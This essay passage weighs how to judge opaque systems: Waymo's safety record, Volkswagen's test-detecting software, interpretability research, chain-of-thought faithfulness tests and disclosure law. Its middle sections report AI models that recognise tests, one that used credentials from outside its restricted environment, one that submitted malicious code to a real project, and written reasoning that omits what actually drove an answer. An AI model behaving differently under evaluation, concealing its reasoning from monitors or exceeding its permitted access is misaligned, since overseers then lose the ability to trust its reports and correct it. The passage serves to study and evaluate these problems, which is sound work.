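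Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and that most of its miles are recent. Its results have also been steady. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at the end of March, after about 220 million miles. The figure was still 82% three months and some 50 million miles later, so the newest miles must themselves have shown a reduction of roughly 80% to 85%. Waymo can therefore check within a few months whether its cars have started injuring more people. It can't do the same for deaths, because 50 million miles is too few to tell, even if nobody dies.

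An overall crash rate can also stay low while a particular fault goes uncorrected. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. It said all its cars had been running the corrected version since 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents did not affect its injury figures, even though children getting off a school bus rely on every car stopping.

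### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles to compare. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

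Waymo had already restricted the rides once that year, after similar incidents in May. It made corrective changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Even setting aside the type of road, the ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure. As with Hinton's hypothetical AI surgeon, a good average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose a car had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary miles but 100 times as many in a situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. It would still have 81% fewer overall, so a problem that a road worker on site might notice would be hard to see in the total.

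Regulators noticed this by watching what the cars did, without examining the software. This supports judging opaque systems by their results. However, regulators had to look at particular situations, including ones in which nobody had yet been hurt, because an average crash rate would not have been enough.

The three cars near Burlingame also show why independence matters. Three human drivers who enter a closed road have made separate mistakes, unless they were following each other, but cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. Insurers worry about this because many claims could arrive at once, but it also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions that are really 100 questions in ten different wordings, and the answers to all ten wordings tend to be right or wrong together. The results are then little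 better as evidence than 100 independent tests. A perfect score would give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for 1,000 independent tests.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the assumption that a product behaves the same way in tests as in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that recognised official emissions tests. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

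More laboratory tests would not have helped. A regulator could have tested the cars 10,000 times without a failure and concluded from the rule of three that they would break the limit less than 0.03% of the time, but that estimate would have held only for cars on laboratory rollers.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and another 5 to 20 times. The researchers discovered this without reading the software, but finding out why took longer. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed correction. It admitted the truth only after regulators had tested the cars again and threatened not to approve its new models.

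This case counts against the argument that cars prove buyers can safely remain ignorant. Owners could not see or smell the difference, and the official tests meant to protect everybody else were wrong for years. But the case also gives that argument some support, since outsiders discovered the deception by measuring results in ordinary use.

### AI models that suspect a test

Unlike a lithium tablet in a drug trial, a current AI model can often tell, or at least suspect, that somebody is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but nobody has to program this ability into AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can notice that a situation seems artificial.

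In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, also described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

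Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may suspect that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested whether the model would use passwords or files from outside the restricted environment it was working in. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Some or all of this improvement may be real, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

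If a model passes 10,000 tests without misbehaving, the rule of three would normally give an upper bound of 0.03% on its rate of misbehavior. But if the model expressed suspicion of being tested in 96% of them, only the other 400 can show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper bound is 25 times as high, at 0.75%. Even those 400 may not be typical, because a model can have suspicions that it doesn't express.

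Discounting every result in which a model considers whether it is being tested is pessimistic, because the model may behave as it would have anyway. It may even behave worse if it assumes that nobody real can get hurt. During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though no harm resulted. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

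Evaluation awareness is a much smaller problem for some kinds of AI than for others. A system that rates mammograms receives an image and returns a number. It has no obvious way to distinguish a trial from routine use, and no reason to behave differently if it could. Evaluation awareness matters most for general-purpose models that work on long tasks and make many choices, because testers want to know what these models will do as well as what they can do.

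### Records from real use

Defenders of opaque AI have a good reply, which is to rely on evidence from real use. A developer that studies a million ordinary uses of its model sees how the model behaves when real people depend on it. If the model wrongly classifies some of those uses as tests, the evidence is still valid, because its behavior then affects real people too. Waymo's 271.3 million miles and the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen are evidence of this kind.

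Real use can also supply the number of trials that the rule of three requires. No laboratory will run three billion tests of a chatbot, but a popular product could reach three billion uses fairly quickly. However, somebody has to notice the failures. Users will usually notice a crash, but they may never discover that an answer about tax was wrong. If users notice and report only one failure in 100, three billion uses without a complaint give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 10 million, rather than one in a billion.

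People also have to bear the risk while the record accumulates. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, the research organisation that also published Kalra and Paddock's report. The modelling found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a strong reason to start early with a system already known to be safer, but a weaker reason to start with one whose safety nobody has established. It does not apply to harms so serious that one case would be too many.

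Finally, outsiders can use these records only if companies share them. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, but not how far the cars have driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its rivals generally do not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. During the study period, Cruise had 50 crashes that would have warranted a police report, but without its mileage the researchers could not tell whether that was many or few.

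## When the makers cannot give the reasons either

Regulators eventually learned why Volkswagen's cars polluted, because the company's engineers had written the software and knew what it did. Camera buyers benefit from the same kind of knowledge. If a shutter sticks, somebody at the factory can say which spring closes it and why the designers chose it. AI developers often can't explain their own models this way, because of how they make them.

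### What developers know about their models

A language model is a very long calculation that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its adjustable values, called parameters, start out random. In training, a computer runs the calculation on real text, compares the result with the token that came next, and works out how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with more text.

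With a single parameter, this is easy to follow. Suppose a model predicts a flat's monthly rent by multiplying its floor area by *w*, which starts at 10. For a flat of 50 square metres that rents for $1,000, it predicts $500. The squared error is (50w − 1,000)², and its slope at w = 10 is 2 × 50 × (500 − 1,000) = −50,000. The training rule is

new w = old w − 0.0001 × slope,

where 0.0001 is a step size that the developer picks. So *w* rises to 15 and the prediction to $750. The next step takes *w* to 17.5, and later steps bring it close to 20.

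Nobody chose the value 20, but anyone can see that it means $20 per square metre. A large language model has billions or trillions of parameters, and hardly any have a meaning that a person could read so directly, because each one plays a small part in many different answers.

Developers still know a lot. They chose the model's design and training text, can repeat any calculation exactly, and can forecast fairly well how much the average error will fall with more data and computing power. They are like a breeder who can produce a good sheepdog without knowing which genes make it herd. Anthropic has introduced its research into language models by admitting that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

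The effects of training can surprise developers too. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which is supposed to make a model behave well, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

People baked good bread long before anybody had heard of yeast cells, and doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody can fully explain, as a defender of opaque AI can point out. But understanding is especially useful when something goes wrong. A camera company can replace a faulty spring and be confident that the colours in the pictures will stay the same. If an AI model produces bad advice about one medicine, its developer can retrain it, but then has to test whether its advice about other medicines has changed.

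### Looking inside a trained model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Many originally hoped to break a neural network into understandable components and explain how these work together, as an engineer could explain a camera. Two leading teams have since turned to more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic over the past year, towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

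This work can recover useful information. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests, so they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. The true rate may be different again, because the researchers only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. But they corrected a misleading result that further ordinary tests would have repeated.

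Another technique reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin", without ever writing "Texas". The technique measures how small changes in the middle of the calculation affect the output, averages this over many texts, and uses the average to translate internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It picks up intermediate steps more reliably than the original, although they present this as an early result.

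Tools that detect concepts inside a model are much better at finding a concept than at showing that no others are present. Suppose a bank's engineers detect "low income" and "new job" while a model assesses an application. They have learned something about the decision, but they can't rule out that the applicant's surname also counted, because the model may represent it in a form their tool misses. By contrast, someone who takes a camera apart can lay out all the parts and know that none are missing.

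Barez (2026) argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that would let a doctor, for example, question a model, get an explanation in medical terms and order a specific correction without knowing how AI works. Such a system would restore much of what the camera buyer has, but the proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

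Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking internally, people learn less about it from the models' written output.

### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Reading what a model writes is still the easiest way to look for its reasons, and it needs no special tools. But it helps only if the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the answer. The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

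1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches its answer on 40 questions because of the hint and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, its rate is 25%.

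*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether models admit to using hints slipped into their questions. When a hint changed its answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the figures made many researchers doubt that anyone could supervise AI by reading its reasoning.

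Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

The difference between 25% and 70% does not show that faithfulness rose by that much in a year. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, it scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the developer may have updated the model.

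The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young's main judge was another AI model, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second method, he searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The table compares the two methods on the same answers.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
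|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model gets credit in the phrase search for mentioning the professor even if it then gives unrelated reasons for its answer. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came seventh of the 12 models under the main judge, with 68.3%, but first under the phrase search, with 98.9%.

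Users may not see an acknowledgement even when the model writes one. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Many providers hide the reasoning while charging for it, so their customers see only the answer.

Real influences on a model's answer are usually less obvious than a sentence about a professor. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The signs appeared in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as a set of emails. Some stated the user's views directly, and others left the model to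 infer them. They then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned them.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the signs came through a tool, and when they had to infer the user's views. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed it by no more than 7 points. This is a problem for a bank that wants to check an AI agent by reading its reasoning, because the agent gets most of its information about applicants by using tools to open files.

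### Whether leaving out a hint proves unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. If a driver says she braked because a child ran into the road, but doesn't mention that the road was wet, her explanation is incomplete but not false.

They also tested reasoning texts that had failed the hint test in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the text had contributed to the answer. In another, they altered the model's parameters to make it forget a single step of the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of their three small models, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

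Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or attached data. They take the rise for the professor hint as evidence that the reasoning was often merely incomplete.

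The figure of 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So a model could reach almost 90% while leaving the hint out about seven times in eight. A refused loan applicant gets one explanation, and if it omits the fact that decided the case, whether researchers would call it unfaithful or incomplete hardly matters to the applicant. The distinction matters more to someone watching for dangerous behaviour, because reasoning that contributes to the answer is worth reading even if it has gaps.

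*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a separate objection, that a model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same question twice. A single run is therefore weak evidence either way, since a switch that looks like the effect of a hint may sometimes be chance.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that hint tests will become less useful as models improve and fall for fewer hints. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do next. In their experiment, a model decided, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

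(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The explanations would have corrected 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best available at the start of 2026. Every model's explanations helped, scoring between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations worked better than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some real information about its own behaviour.

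But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the models making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, putting four women in the car's path, GPT-5.2 swerved the car into the men. Anyone who believed the first explanation would have predicted the second decision wrongly. In the income-prediction task, however, changes of race or sex were no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading.

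In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again. On maths problems, removing a sentence changed the answer about 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but less than 9% of the time for its newer GPT-5.4. On 486 medical questions, it changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. They call reasoning "decorative" when the model does about as well without it.

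A model may depend on its written reasoning even if removing one sentence rarely changes its answer, because several sentences may support the same conclusion. Removing one sentence changed the maths answers of Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only about 1% of the time. Yet its accuracy was 96% when it could reason in writing and 2% when it had to answer at once.

These tests evidently measure different things. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one such test and then gave them others. When both tests involved altering the reasoning text, training for one improved the result on the other in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. A developer that reports a good result on a single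 test may therefore have improved little on the others.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish results from several tests of a model's written reasoning. A model may justify an answer it had already settled on, need to write to think but reveal little in the words, or hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three problems, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes results from a full set of tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations.

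Defenders of opaque AI can fairly say that unfaithful reasoning does not make an answer wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only a weak or inconsistent connection between unfaithful reasoning and incorrect answers. But that finding also means defenders cannot treat a convincing explanation as evidence that an answer is right.

### Rudin's alternative and the pneumonia model

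Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, not opaque models that are explained afterward. She made the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If a separate explanation matches an opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. If it matched every time, it could replace the model.

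One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 100 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is not obviously fair, since it counts a young man with no record as a risk because of his age and sex, but he and his lawyer can see that and object.

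Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia study (2015) shows how reading a model can reveal a danger before anyone uses it. Their model gives each fact about the patient a separate contribution to the risk of death:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model adds up contributions from individual facts about a patient, and from some pairs of facts, to get the logarithm of the odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). A doctor can look at a graph of each contribution and see what the model has learned.

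Suppose that 12% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but the hospital sends them all to intensive care, so only 5% die, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on these outcomes would have data only on the 5% and 10% death rates, so asthma would contribute about −0.75 to the predicted log-odds of death, which cuts the odds by slightly more than half. If the hospital then used the model to decide who could do without intensive care, and so gave all the asthma patients ordinary care, 70 more of every 1,000 would die.

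A doctor who looked at the asthma graph could spot the mistake and change asthma's contribution by hand. Caruana and colleagues found similar patterns that nobody had been looking for, involving chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Deleting asthma from an opaque model's data might not have solved the original problem, because the model could have inferred asthma from something else, such as an inhaler prescription.

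Being able to read the model was not enough, however. The graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only people who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see why this was dangerous. A reader without that knowledge might have concluded that asthma really does protect patients.

### Accuracy and readability

In arguing for accuracy, London assumes that a hospital may have to give up some of it to get a readable model. That was true of models for pneumonia in the 1990s. In an earlier project that included Caruana, a neural network had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical formula. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients. A separate, readable model had learned the pattern about asthma, and they feared that the network had learned it too, along with other patterns they could not see.

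By 2015, Caruana and colleagues no longer had to make that choice. On data from about 14,000 patients, their readable model scored 0.858, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, scored 0.846. Rudin argues that this is common when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or blood pressure, because many models then fit the data about equally well and some are likely to be simple.

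Readability can also improve accuracy. Suppose an opaque model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a readable one makes 60, but staff who read the second model find and correct a fault that caused 15 of its errors. The readable model now makes 45. This doesn't always happen, and the Epic sepsis model shows that even a fairly simple formula can perform badly.

For loans, parole and many medical risk scores, anyone who wants to use an opaque model should therefore have to show that it is more accurate than the best readable model anybody has tried, since a readable model may be just as accurate. Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel in a mammogram means nothing. Rudin's group has built systems that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples, but a hospital would still have to test whether they are as accurate as the opaque system it could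 buy.

Her remedy does not work for large language models. A readable formula needs a fixed list of inputs and one question to answer, whereas a language model accepts any text and may have to draft a contract or correct a program. Nobody knows how to write a short set of rules that does all of this. Publishing the parameters doesn't help either. The largest model that Gema and colleagues tested has 1.6 trillion of them, so reading them at one per second would take about 50,000 years.

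An organisation can sometimes use a language model without letting it make the decision. A bank could use one to find an applicant's income and debts in their documents. The bank could then apply a readable formula to those figures, and the applicant could check the figures and follow the formula. But this works only if the user can say in advance which facts should count, and a doctor who asks a model about puzzling symptoms usually can't.

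### How relying on AI could shrink shared knowledge

Doctors recognised the danger in the pneumonia model because they understood asthma. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, February 2026) presents an economic model of how such knowledge could disappear as people rely on AI.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor needs to know how pneumonia develops and what is wrong with this patient. When people work to understand their own case, they add a little to the shared knowledge. But they have no reason to count that benefit to others when deciding how hard to work, so they learn less than would be best for the community.

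In the model, AI gives people useful advice about their particular case, so they make better decisions at first and put less effort into learning. But the community then adds less to its general knowledge, which makes each person's effort less productive and gives them another reason to leave the work to AI.

A much cruder example shows why this decline can continue indefinitely. Imagine a profession with 100 units of shared knowledge, of which 10% goes out of date each year. Its members add 10 units a year, so the total stays the same. If AI cuts this to 5 units, the total gradually falls to 50 and stays there, because 10% of 50 is 5. But suppose people learn less when there is less knowledge to build on, so that each year they add only 5% of whatever remains. The total then shrinks by 5% a year, halving about every 14 years, and never stops falling.

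Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that general knowledge can eventually vanish if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort in response. Welfare can therefore be highest when the AI is only moderately accurate. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help, and make this loss less likely.

This theoretical result shows that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, not that one has begun. Those assumptions are that general knowledge comes from people's efforts on their own cases, goes out of date if nobody renews it, and makes those efforts more productive, while AI advice replaces them. The conclusion would be weaker if AI systems themselves added enough to general knowledge, or if hospitals paid some doctors to keep investigating cases without AI.

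The assumptions also explain why Sowell's photographers did no harm when they stopped learning chemistry. Camera makers had their own technicians and laboratories, and did not depend on amateurs to discover how film worked. Doctors, by contrast, learn much of what they know about disease by diagnosing patients. If they leave diagnosis to a system that neither they nor its makers can explain, there may eventually be nobody who could look at a graph of asthma and risk and see that something was wrong.

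## When the person at risk is not the buyer

A photographer who dislikes a camera can buy another brand next time. People judged by an AI system, such as loan applicants and defendants, usually cannot punish the seller this way, because somebody else chose the system. Their other options for dealing with a mistake vary.

| Product or system | Who chooses it and pays | Who suffers from a mistake | What that person can do |
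|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The photographer | The photographer | Buy another brand |
| Credit scoring | The bank | The bank if a borrower defaults, the applicant if the refusal is wrong | Try another lender, which may use the same score |
| CV screening | The employer | Mostly the rejected applicant | Apply elsewhere |
| Predicting how much care a patient needs | The insurer | The patient | Appeal, or pay for the care |
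| Accounting software used as evidence in court | The company that prosecutes | The defendant | Contest the evidence |

An employer with 500 applicants for one job needs one good person. If its screening software rejects 50 people who would have done the job well but shortlists five others who would also do it well, the employer still makes a good hire. It has bought results, as Sowell said consumers do, and has no reason to complain. The 50 never learn what happened, and the developer loses no sales because of their rejection.

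### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Of these, 800 have lived in the country for years and 200 arrived recently, and 80% of each group would repay. The bank can choose between two AI systems that make 100 mistakes each. A default costs the bank $5,000, and refusing someone who would repay costs it $1,000 in lost profit. An applicant wrongly refused pays $6,000 more to borrow elsewhere.

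| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among the 640 residents who would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals among the 160 newcomers who would repay | 10 | 60 |
| Loans to residents who default | 40 | 18 |
| Loans to newcomers who default | 10 | 2 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Cost to the bank | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost to wrongly refused applicants | $300,000 | $480,000 |

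Both systems are 90% accurate, but System B saves the bank $120,000 and costs applicants an extra $180,000. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 37.5% of newcomers and about 3% of residents. A bank that counts only its own costs would prefer System B, even if it has nothing against newcomers. Some of the saving may also reach other borrowers as lower interest rates.

### Decision-makers as agents of the public

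Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, offer a way to tell when an organisation like this bank should have to reveal more about its system. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows more about the work. A homeowner has this problem if they can't tell whether a builder has used cheap cement behind the plaster. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that build or use decision-making systems as its agents.

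A court or a benefits office is easy to see as the public's agent because it acts on the public's behalf. The description fits a bank less obviously, since its managers answer to shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg argue that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws already give private firms public duties, and that outsiders can't see how well the firms carry them out. A reader who wouldn't call a bank the public's agent could still accept the rest of the argument, because it needs only those two points.

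When an organisation designs or buys a system, its interests can diverge from the public's. An employer cannot directly measure how good an employee someone will be, so it uses a proxy that is easier to measure. A cheap proxy may be good enough for the employer but bad for the people it misjudges. Amazon, for example, developed a CV-screening system that turned out to disadvantage women.

The interests of the organisation that buys a system and the people at risk from it can also diverge when somebody asks how the system works. Disclosure can cost the organisation money by bringing lawsuits, bad publicity and new competitors, while most of the benefits go to other people. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think that organisations will keep too much secret if the choice is theirs, and that courts and regulators should examine the two usual excuses for secrecy.

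One excuse is that people would game the system, meaning that they would make themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
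4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

A lender that favoured applicants with expensive phones would meet all four conditions, because an applicant could borrow a friend's phone. Counting years of punctual payments would fail the last condition, because people who respond by paying on time become better borrowers. Applicants also can't game their age. The excuse for secrecy is stronger for tax audits, where a published list of warning signs could help people cheat. Even then, the tax office could show the list to an auditor.

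The other excuse is that the system is a trade secret. Secrecy can encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying an expensive invention before its developer has recovered the cost. But a government agency that builds its own system has already paid for it with public money, and a developer that builds one to order can include the cost in the contract. The excuse is more plausible for a product that a company sells to many customers, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that trade secrets normally don't last forever, because competitors can work them out. Competitors can't take apart a scoring system that never leaves the bank's computers, as they could a camera they had bought.

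### Error patterns as a warning

Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators look at how a system's mistakes are distributed before demanding disclosure of its inner workings. If the mistakes fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly take a form that suits the organisation, the law should require the organisation to disclose more unless it can give a good reason not to. System B would meet both conditions, because 80 of its 100 mistakes are wrong refusals and 60 of those affect newcomers.

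A bank has no repayment data for the applicants it refuses, but it knows whom it accepts. Systems A and B both approve 80% of residents, but System A approves 80% of newcomers and System B approves 51%. The bank could publish those percentages without revealing anything that a competitor could copy or an applicant could exploit.

The gap wouldn't prove that System B treats newcomers badly, because they might be less likely to repay. If two groups do differ in how likely they are to repay, even an imperfect system built in good faith will usually make more mistakes of one kind in one group. This is why Cofone and Strandburg would let the bank rebut the presumption. But if the bank tested System B by lending to a random sample of the people it had refused, about 61% of the newcomers would repay, compared with 12% of the residents, and the bank would then struggle to defend the system.

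An organisation can also disclose different things to different people. An applicant needs to know which facts counted and whether they were correct, and the public needs approval and error rates for each group. An auditor may need the code and training data, in confidence, while competitors need none of this. Cofone and Strandburg note that even if nobody can explain a system's calculations, an organisation can disclose what the system is meant to predict and what data it was trained on. So a neural network's opacity doesn't justify withholding other information about the system.

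### Denials that few patients appealed

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone applies the framework to nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but the news site STAT found that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, which left staff little room to disagree. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool came into use.

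According to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the share of all denials that were mistakes was probably below 90%. But if even 10% of the denials that weren't appealed were mistakes, almost 1,000 patients would have wrongly lost coverage, more than 50 times as many as got it back.

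An ordinary business would notice if nine in ten complaints were justified, but this insurer saved money on each mistaken denial that nobody appealed. Cofone emphasises that regulators could have spotted the problem from the appeal and reversal rates, without seeing any code. The insurer resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal policies, training materials and documents about its AI review board.

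### The Horizon prosecutions

The best-documented case of people harmed by software they couldn't examine predates modern AI. Subpostmasters run most British post offices as their own businesses, and they had to replace any money missing from their branch's accounts. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover them, and it prosecuted many of the subpostmasters itself.

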